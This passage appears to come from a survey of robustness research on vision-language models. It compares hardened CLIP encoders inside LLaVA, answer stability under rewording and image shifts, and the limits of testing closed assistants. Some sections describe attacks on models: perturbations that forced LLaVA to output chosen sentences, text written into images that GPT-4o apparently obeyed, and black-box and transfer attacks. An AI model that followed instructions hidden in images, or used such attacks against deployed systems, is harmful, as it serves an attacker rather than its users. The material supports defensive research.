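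The loss also ignores the length of the vector, because cosine similarity measures only its direction. Suppose an encoder used to give an image the vector (3, 4) and now gives it (30, 40). Its cosine similarity with every text is the same as before, so TeCoA's loss doesn't change. But the first LLaVA multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$, and

$$W(10\,\phi(x)) = 10\,W\phi(x)$$

so the language model would receive values ten times as large as those it was trained on. FARE's loss would penalise this change heavily, since the squared distance between the two vectors is 2,025.

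Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the part connecting the encoder to the language model could fix the problem with length, but they see no easy remedy for the dependence on class names.

They also measured each encoder's average squared distance from the original CLIP over 500 ImageNet photographs. On clean photographs, the distance was 292.7 for TeCoA-4 and 47.6 for FARE-4. Under attack at 4/255, it was 335.0 for TeCoA-4, 81.9 for FARE-4 and 903.8 for the original CLIP. Most of TeCoA-4's distance is therefore present without an attack. FARE was trained to minimise this distance, so its lower figures are expected and don't by themselves show that its vectors are more useful.

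A short proof links the distance to classification. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}$$

If the new vector stays close to the old one, relative to its length, the image matches any text, not only ImageNet's class names, about as well as before. This guarantee doesn't extend to LLaVA, because FARE's loss covers only the class token, to save memory, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues found no benefit from including all the tokens in early experiments, but only tests on the whole system can show whether the protection extends to the language model.

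### The ImageNet lead disappears

The table shows accuracy, or CIDEr scores for captions, on clean images and then under attack at 4/255. The first two rows are for the encoder alone, used as a zero-shot classifier. The others are for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder plugged in and nothing retrained. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs.

| Task | Original CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
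|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% → 0.0% | 75.2% → 44.3% | 70.4% → 33.3% |
| 13 other classification datasets | 73.1% → 0.0% | 54.2% → 31.9% | 61.1% → 32.4% |
| VQA v2 | 74.5% → 0.0% | 63.2% → 31.7% | 68.3% → 30.5% |
| TextVQA | 37.1% → 0.0% | 20.7% → 9.3% | 27.6% → 10.9% |
| COCO captions | 115.5 → 3.1 | 88.3 → 35.3 | 102.4 → 40.9 |

TeCoA-4 leads FARE-4 by 11 points on attacked ImageNet photographs. With 1,000 photographs, that is about five standard errors, even if the two results are treated as independent. On attacked VQA v2 images, TeCoA-4 leads by 1.2 points on a sample of 500, well within the standard error of about 2.9 points. It trails by 5.1 points on clean VQA v2 images, and it also trails on TextVQA and captions, both with and without an attack.

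TeCoA-4's lead over FARE-4 on ImageNet disappears in the second row of the table, where the task is still classification and only the datasets have changed. The near-tie on VQA v2 is therefore not strong evidence that classification and question answering need different kinds of robustness. TeCoA-4 was trained on ImageNet's labels and FARE-4 was not, so much of TeCoA-4's advantage is probably skill at ImageNet itself. TeCoA-2 even beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet photographs, by 80.2% to 74.9%. The average over the other 13 datasets would have predicted the VQA v2 result much better than ImageNet did.

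The size of the drop is misleading here too. TeCoA-4 loses fewer points than FARE-4 on VQA v2 under attack (31.5 versus 37.8) only because it starts lower.

Neither result under attack is good in absolute terms, since both are well below the 43.0% that Goyal and colleagues' question-only system scored on VQA v2.

Preventing an attacker from dictating the model's answer is easier than keeping its answers correct. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 images each. At a perturbation size of 4/255, they succeeded in all 150 cases with the original encoder and in none with the hardened encoders TeCoA-4 and FARE-4. A hardened model can therefore resist every attempt to make it output a chosen sentence and still get more than two-thirds of ordinary questions wrong under attack.

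### The cost on clean images

Hardening the encoder lowers accuracy on unattacked images. On VQA v2, LLaVA loses 8% of its accuracy with FARE-4 and 15% with TeCoA-4. On TextVQA, it loses 26% and 44%.

Guessing explains part of the difference between the two datasets, because it helps much less on questions such as what a shop sign says. If the question-only score of 43.0% is again used as an estimate of LLaVA's accuracy without the image, the two encoders remove roughly 20% and 36% of the accuracy LLaVA gains from the image on VQA v2. These figures are much closer to those for TextVQA.

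Scores fall similarly on POPE, a test of object hallucination in which the model must answer whether a particular object is in a picture. Some of the absent objects are common or often appear alongside the objects shown. LLaVA's F1 score on clean images was 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Always answering "yes" would score 66.7 if half the correct answers are "yes", so the drop is larger than it looks. Schlarmann and colleagues describe it as an increase in hallucination, but F1 also falls when a model misses objects that are there. In one of their examples, LLaVA with TeCoA-4 answers that there are no people in a picture that clearly shows a crowd.

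Training at a smaller budget lowers the cost but also gives less protection. With FARE-2, LLaVA scores 71.7% on clean VQA v2 images and 23.0% under attack at 4/255. Whether any of this is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. If a share $\pi$ of images is attacked at 4/255, FARE-4 gives a higher average accuracy than the original encoder when

$$30.5\,\pi > (74.5 - 68.3)(1 - \pi)$$

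which means that $\pi$ must exceed about 17%. Few users would meet perturbed images that often. The better argument for a hardened encoder is that some attacks do far more harm than an ordinary wrong answer.

### Does vector length matter?

A third method, which Hossain and Imteaj (2024) introduced in *Sim-CLIP*, offers a partial check on the argument about length, because its loss ignores length as TeCoA's does. Like FARE, it uses no labels. If $R_c$ is the vector of a clean image and $R_p$ that of its perturbed version, the loss is

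$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(R_p, \mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big) + \cos\big(R_c, \mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the trainer to treat a vector as fixed. Without that step, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same vector. Both vectors come from the encoder in training, so no term in the loss ties them to CLIP's original ones.

Schlarmann and colleagues' reasoning implies that this should harm LLaVA's answers on clean images, but Hossain and Imteaj found the opposite. On OK-VQA, their encoder trained at 4/255 scored 58.6% on clean images and 38.5% under attack at the same budget, while FARE-4 scored 53.5% and 34.8%.

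Their attack may have been weak, though. They report a caption score of 83.5 for FARE-4 under attack at 4/255, about twice the 40.9 that Schlarmann and colleagues measured with the same encoder and language model. In a retest by Malik, with both encoders retrained for larger images, FARE-4 did slightly better than Sim-CLIP. Averaged over four VQA datasets, FARE-4 scored 48.5% on clean images and 14.2% under a strong attack at 8/255, while Sim-CLIP scored 46.4% and 13.1%.

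So the evidence doesn't show how much vector length matters. The two methods treat length differently, but FARE is also the only one that compares the new vectors with CLIP's originals. A cleaner test would be to train FARE twice, once with its squared distance and once with cosine similarity to the same frozen vectors.

### Encoders hardened on web-scale data

FARE stays close to the original CLIP, which is convenient but may limit how robust the encoder can become. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach, and Malik's 2026 study, by an overlapping group, extended it. Both start with an encoder that others have already trained to resist perturbations, then train LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with it.

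The candidate encoders were trained on very different data. Some, such as ViT-B/16 (AT), were classifiers adversarially trained only on ImageNet. The AdvXL encoders were adversarially trained on web-scale image-text data with a CLIP-style loss, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The AdvXLCLIP encoders had only the web-scale training.

Training LLaVA around every candidate would take a lot of computation, so Malik uses a cheaper test to choose among them. It works in three steps:

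1. Take a hardened encoder $\phi_r$ and CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$, and learn a single matrix $W$ that maps the first encoder's vectors to the second's. The study's main text gives the loss for each image as $1 - \cos(\phi_c(x), W\phi_r(x))$, while its appendix uses squared distance.
2. Use the mapped vectors $W\phi_r(x)$ with CLIP's text encoder for zero-shot classification.
3. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD at 1/255 and measure how many the system still classifies correctly.

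A high score means that a simple linear map can connect the encoder's vectors to language without losing their robustness. AdvXL encoders did clearly better than the ImageNet-only classifiers. In the 2025 version of the test, Malik and colleagues report that the large web-trained encoders reached 40–85% accuracy under attack, depending on the dataset, while the smaller ImageNet-only ones scored less than 60% on every dataset.

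The results inside LLaVA followed the same order. The table gives average accuracy over VQA v2, OK-VQA, TextVQA and VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs). The attack is the combined end-to-end attack at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Data used for hardening | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | ImageNet | 36.6% | 10.1% |
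| FARE-4 | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H | web, then ImageNet | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | web, then ImageNet | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Malik presents the alignment test as a way to predict which encoders will work in a multimodal model, but so far only three of the hardened encoders in the test, ViT-B/16 (AT), AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, have also been used in LLaVA. ViT-B/16 (AT), the one that did badly, is also much smaller than the other two. The test would be more convincing if it correctly ranked a dozen encoders of similar size.

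Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE-4 by 11.7 points on average. Its size doesn't explain the lead, because both models have the same architecture as CLIP's encoder. The gain is about 18.5 points on both VQA v2 and OK-VQA and 10.8 on TextVQA, but FARE-4 is 0.9 points ahead on VizWiz.

Some of the gain may come from how LLaVA was trained rather than from the encoder. Malik describes FARE-4 as a plug-and-play baseline but also lists it among models that went through standard LLaVA training, so it's unclear whether the language model paired with FARE-4 had the same chance to adapt. The training method does matter, since LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 22.7% on VizWiz under attack when Malik updated the language model with a small set of added weights, and 15.8% when Malik trained all of the language model's weights.

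The clearest evidence on hardening for classification comes from two encoders in the same family. AdvXLCLIP-H went through only the web-scale stage, while AdvXL-H was also adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Inside LLaVA, clean → attacked at 8/255 | AdvXLCLIP-H (web only) | AdvXL-H (web, then ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 42.3% → 17.8% | 21.0% → 8.1% |
| OK-VQA | 54.9% → 26.9% | 51.2% → 23.0% |
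| COCO captions | 122.7 → 57.2 | 106.3 → 43.9 |

The ImageNet stage lowers every score, including those under attack, and halves accuracy on TextVQA. Learning ImageNet's labels does little to make an encoder preserve the shapes of letters. As with TeCoA, further hardening the encoder as an ImageNet classifier made it less useful for answering questions. The encoder trained only on web data nearly matches the original CLIP's 42.9% on clean TextVQA images, so robustness doesn't require a large loss of clean accuracy. On POPE, LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L scores 83.4, between FARE-4's 77.1 and the original CLIP's 86.4.

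### Adversarial training with a fragile encoder

Instead of hardening the encoder separately, Malik used the original CLIP encoder and attacked the images during LLaVA's instruction tuning, with three PGD steps at 4/255 on each training image. Average VQA accuracy on clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the combined attack stayed at about zero.

Attacking the images cut LLaVA's score on VQA v2 from 49.0% to 1.1%, so the model hadn't simply learned to ignore them. Malik suggests that training on such unstable visual features disrupts the connection between image and language without strengthening it.

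The encoder stayed frozen in this experiment, so only the projection layer and the language model could adapt to vectors that an attacker could change almost arbitrarily. The failure therefore doesn't rule out using adversarial training to make CLIP robust. TeCoA and FARE start from the same fragile encoder and succeed to some extent because they train the encoder itself.

The same procedure did help when Malik started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Average VQA accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. When Malik also updated the encoder instead of keeping it frozen, the average caption score under attack was 35.1 rather than 43.5, perhaps because brief training on LLaVA's data undid some of the robustness that the encoder had gained from far more images.

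Randomly transforming each image, a defence that takes less compute, also worked when Malik tested added noise against an attacker who averages the loss over several noisy copies. With noise added, LLaVA using the original CLIP encoder still did about as well as hardened models, though Malik doesn't claim the same against attackers who know everything about the system and adapt to it.

Some multimodal models use two vision encoders, and hardening only one of them gives almost no protection. Malik paired the hardened AdvXL-G with the original CLIP in LLaVA and ran a single APGD attack at 4/255. On VQA v2, accuracy under attack was 52.1% with AdvXL-G alone, 34.8% with CLIP alone and 32.6% with both. The pair scored 76.3% on clean images, so a developer who tested only those would see no problem. Malik and colleagues had found the same pattern in captioning, where adding CLIP cut AdvXL-G's score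 under attack from 93.2 to 18.1.

An encoder that resists small adversarial perturbations in classification also protects question answering if the language model can still use its vectors and doesn't also take input from an unprotected encoder. The vectors remain usable if training keeps them close to the originals, as FARE does, or if the language model is trained to use the new ones. But an encoder's rank on attacked ImageNet photographs doesn't reliably carry over to question answering.

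### Other changes to the image

Hardening against perturbations can make a model more sensitive to other changes. Malik applied 15 of the standard corruptions to VQA v2 images and measured the share of its accuracy LLaVA lost between the mildest and most severe levels.

| Corruption | Original CLIP | FARE-4 | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 7.8% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Low contrast | 13.3% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
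| Motion blur | 12.9% | 22.3% | 19.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.2% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| Glass blur | 28.0% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| JPEG compression | 10.4% | 1.9% | −0.7% |

FARE-4 lost more accuracy than the original CLIP on 12 of the 15 corruptions, and AdvXLCLIP-L lost more on eight. AdvXLCLIP-L did better than the original on pixelation, JPEG compression and the three kinds of noise, which mostly alter fine detail, as adversarial perturbations do. Both hardened encoders did much worse than the original on fog and low contrast, which change large areas of the picture. The measure leaves out accuracy lost between the clean image and the mildest corruption, so it may understate the total loss.

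Hardened encoders also do worse under some distribution shifts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP models with six hardened ones, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. As zero-shot classifiers, the hardened models averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. Ordinary CLIP did better on both.

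Schlarmann and colleagues' results suggest that a general loss of accuracy doesn't entirely explain the hardened encoders' lower scores on ImageNet-A. TeCoA-4 is as accurate as the original CLIP on clean ImageNet photographs, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 74.3%, compared with 87.9% for the original. Training on ImageNet's labels could have caused this drop. Radford and colleagues found that fitting a classifier to those labels didn't help CLIP on shifted images either. But FARE-4 was trained without labels, and it still lost more accuracy on ImageNet-R (7.7 points) than on ImageNet (4.5 points).

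Jia and colleagues extended their comparison to question answering and found that SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP from Google, was the most stable. That result is weak evidence about the encoders, because each family was paired with a different language model. The CLIP encoders fed a small network that reads questions with an LSTM, an older and much simpler kind of language model, while SigLIP2's encoder was part of PaliGemma 2, which uses Gemma 2. The BLIP-2 models used still other language models, and one of them was also given worked examples. SigLIP2's lead could come from a better encoder or from a language model that handles poor visual information better. Separating these explanations would require testing each encoder with the same language model, as Malik did with LLaVA.

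## Does the answer stay the same when the question is reworded or the image barely moves?

Most users seldom encounter fog, elastic distortion or adversarial perturbations in their images. A gentler test makes small changes that should not affect the answer, such as shifting the image a few pixels sideways or replacing "Are there two sheep?" with "Does the picture show two sheep?" Answer stability means the model gives the same answer each time, whether or not it is right.

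### Stability and accuracy measure different things

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, measure stability with entropy. They take a set of equivalent versions of one item (an image and a question), including the original, and record the model's answer to each. If $p_a$ is the share of versions that get the answer $a$, the entropy in bits is

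$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

Suppose that the right answer to a question is "yes" and that a model answers ten versions of it.

| "Yes" answers | "No" answers | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 10% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The model in the last row is perfectly stable but always wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues call an item stable only if the entropy of its answers is zero, so a single different answer makes it unstable. The measure also counts "two" and "a pair" as different answers, so they used questions with a few fixed answers or asked for a single word or phrase.

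Average accuracy can hide instability, because answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found changes in both directions in text-only language models. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, rewording changed 8–23% of the answers with no detectable effect on accuracy. Even the most stable system, SlideChat, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the task varied. Yet removing the slide had no detectable effect on SlideChat's accuracy, so a test that altered only the image could have made it look very robust.

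### Small changes to the image

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of each image. Eight shifted the image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with the strip that left one edge reappearing at the other. The rest cropped the image slightly, added a thin border, shrank it by 10%, rotated it by 30 degrees or wrote a short text over it. The test items came from NaturalBench, TextVQA, SeedBench and DocVQA, a set of questions about documents.

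In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, then changed its answer when the picture moved two pixels to the left. Across five open models on NaturalBench, 4–9% of the altered images changed the answer, but 23–52% of the items had at least one altered image that did so. LLaVA-1.5 was the most stable of the five. This may partly be because it shrinks every image to 336 pixels, which reduces a four-pixel shift in a 1,024-pixel image to little more than one pixel.

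Instability also depends on the type of question. On SeedBench, shifting the image sideways changed at least one answer for 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the overall scene.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested two commercial models on 560 NaturalBench items. Each cell below gives the share of altered images that changed the answer, then the share of items with at least one changed answer.

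| Change | Altered copies per image | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller image | 1 | 8% / 8% | 6% / 6% |
| Smaller image with a border | 2 | 8% / 11% | 8% / 10% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 2 | 8% / 15% | 8% / 16% |
| Slight crop or border | 8 | 8% / 18% | 7% / 17% |
| Sideways shift | 8 | 8% / 19% | 7% / 17% |

For GPT-4o, the share of changed answers is the same in every row, but the share of affected items rises from 8% to 19%. Much of that rise comes from trying more copies. If each of $k$ copies independently changed the answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one change would be

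$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.08$ and $k = 8$, that is 49%. The measured 19% is far lower because the changes cluster on certain items. For an affected item, the answer changed under an average of about $8 \times 0.08 / 0.19 = 3.4$ of the eight shifts.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked three open models about the colour of an object, using an original question and seven rewordings. On average, a reworded question got the same answer as the original 93.9% of the time, but all eight wordings got the same answer for only 81.7% of the images. A study that tries more variants can therefore report a much larger share of items whose answers change, even for the same model.

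### Some answers would change anyway

A commercial model can give different answers to the same input. Even with random sampling off, small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change the answer when two options score almost equally. A tester therefore needs to know how often the answer changes when the same input is repeated.

The comparison published by Rosenfeld and colleagues has no repeat-run baseline, so the share of GPT-4o's changed answers that the image shifts caused is unknown. If GPT-4o chose between two answers with equal probability on 16% of the items and always gave the same answer on the rest, eight repeats of the unaltered image would change 8% of the answers and affect about 16% of the items at least once. Those figures are close to the 8% and 19% that they measured for sideways shifts. A 30-degree rotation also changed no more of GPT-4o's answers than a shift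 of a few pixels did, which is suspicious.

A model's answer can change even when the image and question stay the same. To account for this, an evaluator can send the original image and question as many times as there are altered copies, then compare how often the answer changes in each case. If repeats changed 5% of the answers and shifts changed 8%, the shifts would account for about 3 percentage points.

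The results for open models are more reliable, since researchers can run them with sampling off on their own hardware. The share of answers that change also depends on how the image is altered, which run-to-run noise alone would not explain. With Phi-3.5-Vision, reducing the image by 10% changed 2% of the answers, while rotation changed 16%. Some of the answers that changed under rotation should have changed, because NaturalBench includes questions about direction, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

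### Are stable answers more likely to be right?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared that figure with the model's accuracy on the stable items alone. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Answer stable under | Share of items | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 67% | 85% | about 66% |
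| Translations | 61% | 87% | about 66% |
| Visual changes | 71% | 88% | about 56% |
| All of these | 43% | 91% | about 69% |

When visual changes altered the answer, the model's accuracy on the original item was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Instability is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Uncertainty most likely causes both the errors and the changes, since visual stability correlated strongly with the model's confidence (0.76).

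The stability of one model's answers can also help predict whether another model is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the stability of small open models' answers to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. The classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with 92% precision, while using Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% at the same precision. The gain is moderate, since accepting every answer would already have given 82% precision.

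Stability is weaker evidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, redrew charts in eight styles without changing the data. On 97 of 900 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer was wrong but largely stable across the styles. Testing more styles would not expose an error that the model repeats in every style.

A tester can instead change the data so that the right answer must change by a known amount. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 20 and a model reads every value 5 too high, so it reports 25. If the tester doubles the bar to 40, the model reports 45. Doubling its first answer would give 50, and the mismatch exposes the error.

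Doubling would miss a model that reads every value 10% too high, since its answers of 22 and 44 are consistent. Adding 10 to the original bar exposes this model, because it reports 33 where its first answer implies 32. In general, if the model reports $\alpha a + \beta$ for a true value $a$, multiplying the data by $c$ and adding $\delta$ to it leave these mismatches:

$$\beta(1-c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta(\alpha - 1)$$

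For any $c \neq 1$ and $\delta \neq 0$, both are zero only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, meaning the model reads the chart correctly. The two edits together therefore catch every error of this form. Real errors are more varied, and the full set of edits flagged 54% of the 97 stable mistakes while wrongly flagging 14% of correct answers. NaturalBench similarly pairs photographs so that the right answer changes from one to the other.

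Training a model only for stability can make it useless. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only to keep its answer the same when a question was reworded learned to give the same answer to every question. Adding a penalty for wrong answers prevented this.

### Changes to the question and the answer format

A classifier with a fixed list of labels receives no question, so rewording can't change its answer. CLIP comes closest to having this kind of instability, because its accuracy depends slightly on the wording of the template around each label.

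Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write ten rewordings of each question and translate it into 11 languages, with a request to answer in English. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to all the rewordings for 67% of the items, as the table above shows. For some of the remaining 33%, the answer may have changed because the language model accidentally changed the question's meaning. Human rewordings are less likely to have this problem, and an earlier dataset, VQA-Rephrasings (2019), used them for questions from VQA v2.

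Other early tests changed more than the wording. CARETS (2022) included negated questions, whose right answers should change. For AdVQA (2021) and Adversarial VQA (2021), people wrote new questions to make a VQA model fail. These two datasets measure accuracy on hard questions more than stability, because the questions are not equivalent versions of easier ones. As with ImageNet-A, a low score also means less for the models that people were trying to fool.

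The form of the question matters as well as its wording. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each lost more than 15% of their correct answers. These losses may include lucky guesses that the model failed to repeat, and the figure excludes wrong answers that became right.

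Extra text can also change a model's answer. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated Wikipedia passages after the question, which generally lowered accuracy and shifted answers towards "no". The effect was stronger when the prompt introduced the passage as a caption that might describe the image.

DARE, a benchmark by Sterz and colleagues, shows how the scores of models from 2023 and 2024 can change with the prompt, the answer options, the output format and the number of correct options. On questions about culture, Gemini Flash averaged 83.8% across three equivalent prompts and GPT-4 averaged 78.3%. The standard deviations across prompts were 7 and 6 points respectively, so a single prompt could easily have put GPT-4 ahead.

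DARE's counting questions give the clearest evidence on the effect of rewording answer options, because the correct number stays the same while its phrasing changes, for example from "3" to "there are 3". Gemini Flash answered 57.2% of the questions correctly with one set of options, but only 36.4% correctly with all three sets. The second score would also have been 57.2% if its answers were perfectly stable, and about 19% ($0.572^3$) if its errors were independent across sets.

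In another version, any number of the four options could be correct, including none, which lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 6.25%. When Idefics2 had to reply in JSON, it scored 100% on questions with no correct option and 0% on all the others. It could not write JSON, so the scoring code presumably counted each failed reply as selecting no options.

### Misleading words in the picture

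According to *QuISE* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a misleading written label in an image could make CLIP classify an object by the label instead of its appearance, even when the label didn't hide the object.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested in *SCAM* whether this weakness carries over to multimodal models. They took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For comparison, they made copies with the writing covered. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word.

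| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the encoder in LLaVA) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. LLaVA did better with the same encoder, so the label the encoder chooses does not determine the multimodal model's answer. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the difference between the two LLaVA models to the larger language model. Size can't fully explain it, because Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71.0%.

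Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA with a more resistant encoder, which lost 25 points on these photographs as a classifier, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new LLaVA did no better than the old one. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the prompt didn't help either.

GPT-4o looks far less robust in the test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who wrote six short texts in red near the centre of each picture. Two of the texts were "YES" and "NO", and the other four told the model to answer "Yes", "No", "Maybe" or "I don't know". At least one text changed the answer for 92% of images with GPT-4o and 41% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

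Individually, the texts changed 34% of GPT-4o's answers. If a model always followed "Maybe" and "I don't know" and ignored the other four texts, two in six of its answers (33%) would change, and every image would count as affected. GPT-4o's figures are close to that pattern, but confirming it would require the results for each text. If the pattern holds, GPT-4o read the words correctly and followed them.

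When the right answer was "yes", the instruction to answer "No" lowered accuracy from 73% to 52%, while the instruction to answer "Yes" raised it to 81%, so the texts did more than cover the picture. Neither instruction made much difference to questions with lettered options.

Whether obeying such text is an error depends on whose instructions the model should follow. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) makes the user's wishes explicit. Its images contain a printed task, such as classifying a restaurant review, but the user asks only for a transcription of the text. Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Negative", a reasonable classification of the review but not what the user asked for. After training that included such conflicts, it transcribed the text.

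Newer commercial models remain susceptible to misleading text, at least on a difficult task. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 whether images were real or fake, then added text to the images that each model had judged correctly. On one of the two datasets, random words reversed 4–9% of the correct verdicts, while false labels and instructions reversed 33–61%. The random words had the same size and position as the misleading text, so covering part of the image explains little of the effect.

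A bare label such as "REAL" gives no instruction but was often about as effective as one, so following instructions doesn't fully explain the effect either. The models may have used the label as evidence when images were hard to classify. Without any added text, GPT-5.4 recognised only 49% of the fake images in that dataset, whereas the objects in the sticky-note photographs were easy for nearly every model. When Lee and colleagues ran the same models with and without reasoning, the misleading additions succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons, and some of the written explanations cited the added text as evidence.

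## What can be tested on a closed commercial assistant?

Anyone with an account can measure how much a commercial assistant's accuracy falls on a particular set of images and questions by sending it altered photographs and scoring its replies. Stronger claims are harder to support because the company keeps the model on its own servers and outsiders see only its replies.

Even simple tests can give misleading results. In *Shifted Reality*, Agarwal and Mowar rotated, darkened, blurred or cropped a few photographs from VizWiz and asked GPT-4V the questions that came with them. It mistook an upside-down Hulk toy for the Green Goblin. After they cropped the calorie count out of a picture of a juice bottle, it still gave the correct figure, 50. GPT-4V had probably recalled the number from its training data, but a tester who counted only correct answers would credit it with robustness to cropping.

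### What an outside tester lacks

Without the weights, a tester can't compute gradients, and so can't run the end-to-end attacks that left LLaVA with no correct answers. Some older commercial services offered a partial substitute. Google's image-labelling service returned a probability with each of its top labels, and *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used those probabilities to tell whether a small change was bringing the service closer to an error. An assistant usually returns only text, so a tester sees the same reply, "a sheep", whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

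This rules out claims about the worst case. As with the attacks on LLaVA's encoder, accuracy under the attacks a tester has tried is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If a tester attacks 100 photographs and the model describes all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on that attack's success rate is about 3%, but a better attack could succeed more often.

Without the training data, a tester can't claim that a model handles unfamiliar kinds of image, or calculate its effective robustness. Scores on public collections of perturbed images are also hard to interpret. Once a collection has been online for a few years, a new model may do well on it because the images were in its training data.

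Outsiders also rarely know exactly how a service resizes or compresses an image before the vision encoder receives it. Suppose the service shrinks a picture by averaging each block of $k \times k$ pixels. If the tester added independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, the noise that reaches the encoder has standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{received}} = \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

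Halving the width and height therefore halves the noise. It may also cancel much of a finely patterned adversarial perturbation, but an attacker who knew about the resizing could allow for it. Outside tests can support a claim about the whole service at a stated severity or budget, but not about the model inside it.

Developers can run all the tests that outsiders can't, but they choose what to publish. In its system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI warned that the model could miss text in an image and misjudge positions and colours. When testers showed it several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. These were individual examples, not error rates under blur, noise or attack.

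### Models that change and disappear

A robustness claim about a commercial model can also be retested only while the company keeps that model available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 6 June 2024 that it would retire the two GPT-4V versions in its API. It closed them to new users eleven days later and shut them down on 6 December 2024. Since then, nobody has been able to rerun a GPT-4V test through the API.

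Microsoft announced in *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* that it would automatically move customers using GPT-4V through its cloud to a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and that some vision features would stop working. A tester who measured accuracy on clean images before the switch and on corrupted images after it would have compared two different models. Sending clean and corrupted images in random order over the same period avoids this problem, because any change in the model then affects both sets.

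Newer results will soon be just as hard to repeat. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, including the version that Kisel and colleagues tested, on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced GPT-4o's retirement only three months ahead. GPT-4V was a preview model, and these may get as little as two weeks' notice.

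### Attacks computed on other models

An attacker who can't inspect a commercial model can compute a perturbation on public models and try it on the closed one. These transfer attacks succeed because different vision encoders often share weaknesses. Using several public models usually helps, since the perturbation then depends less on the quirks of any one model.

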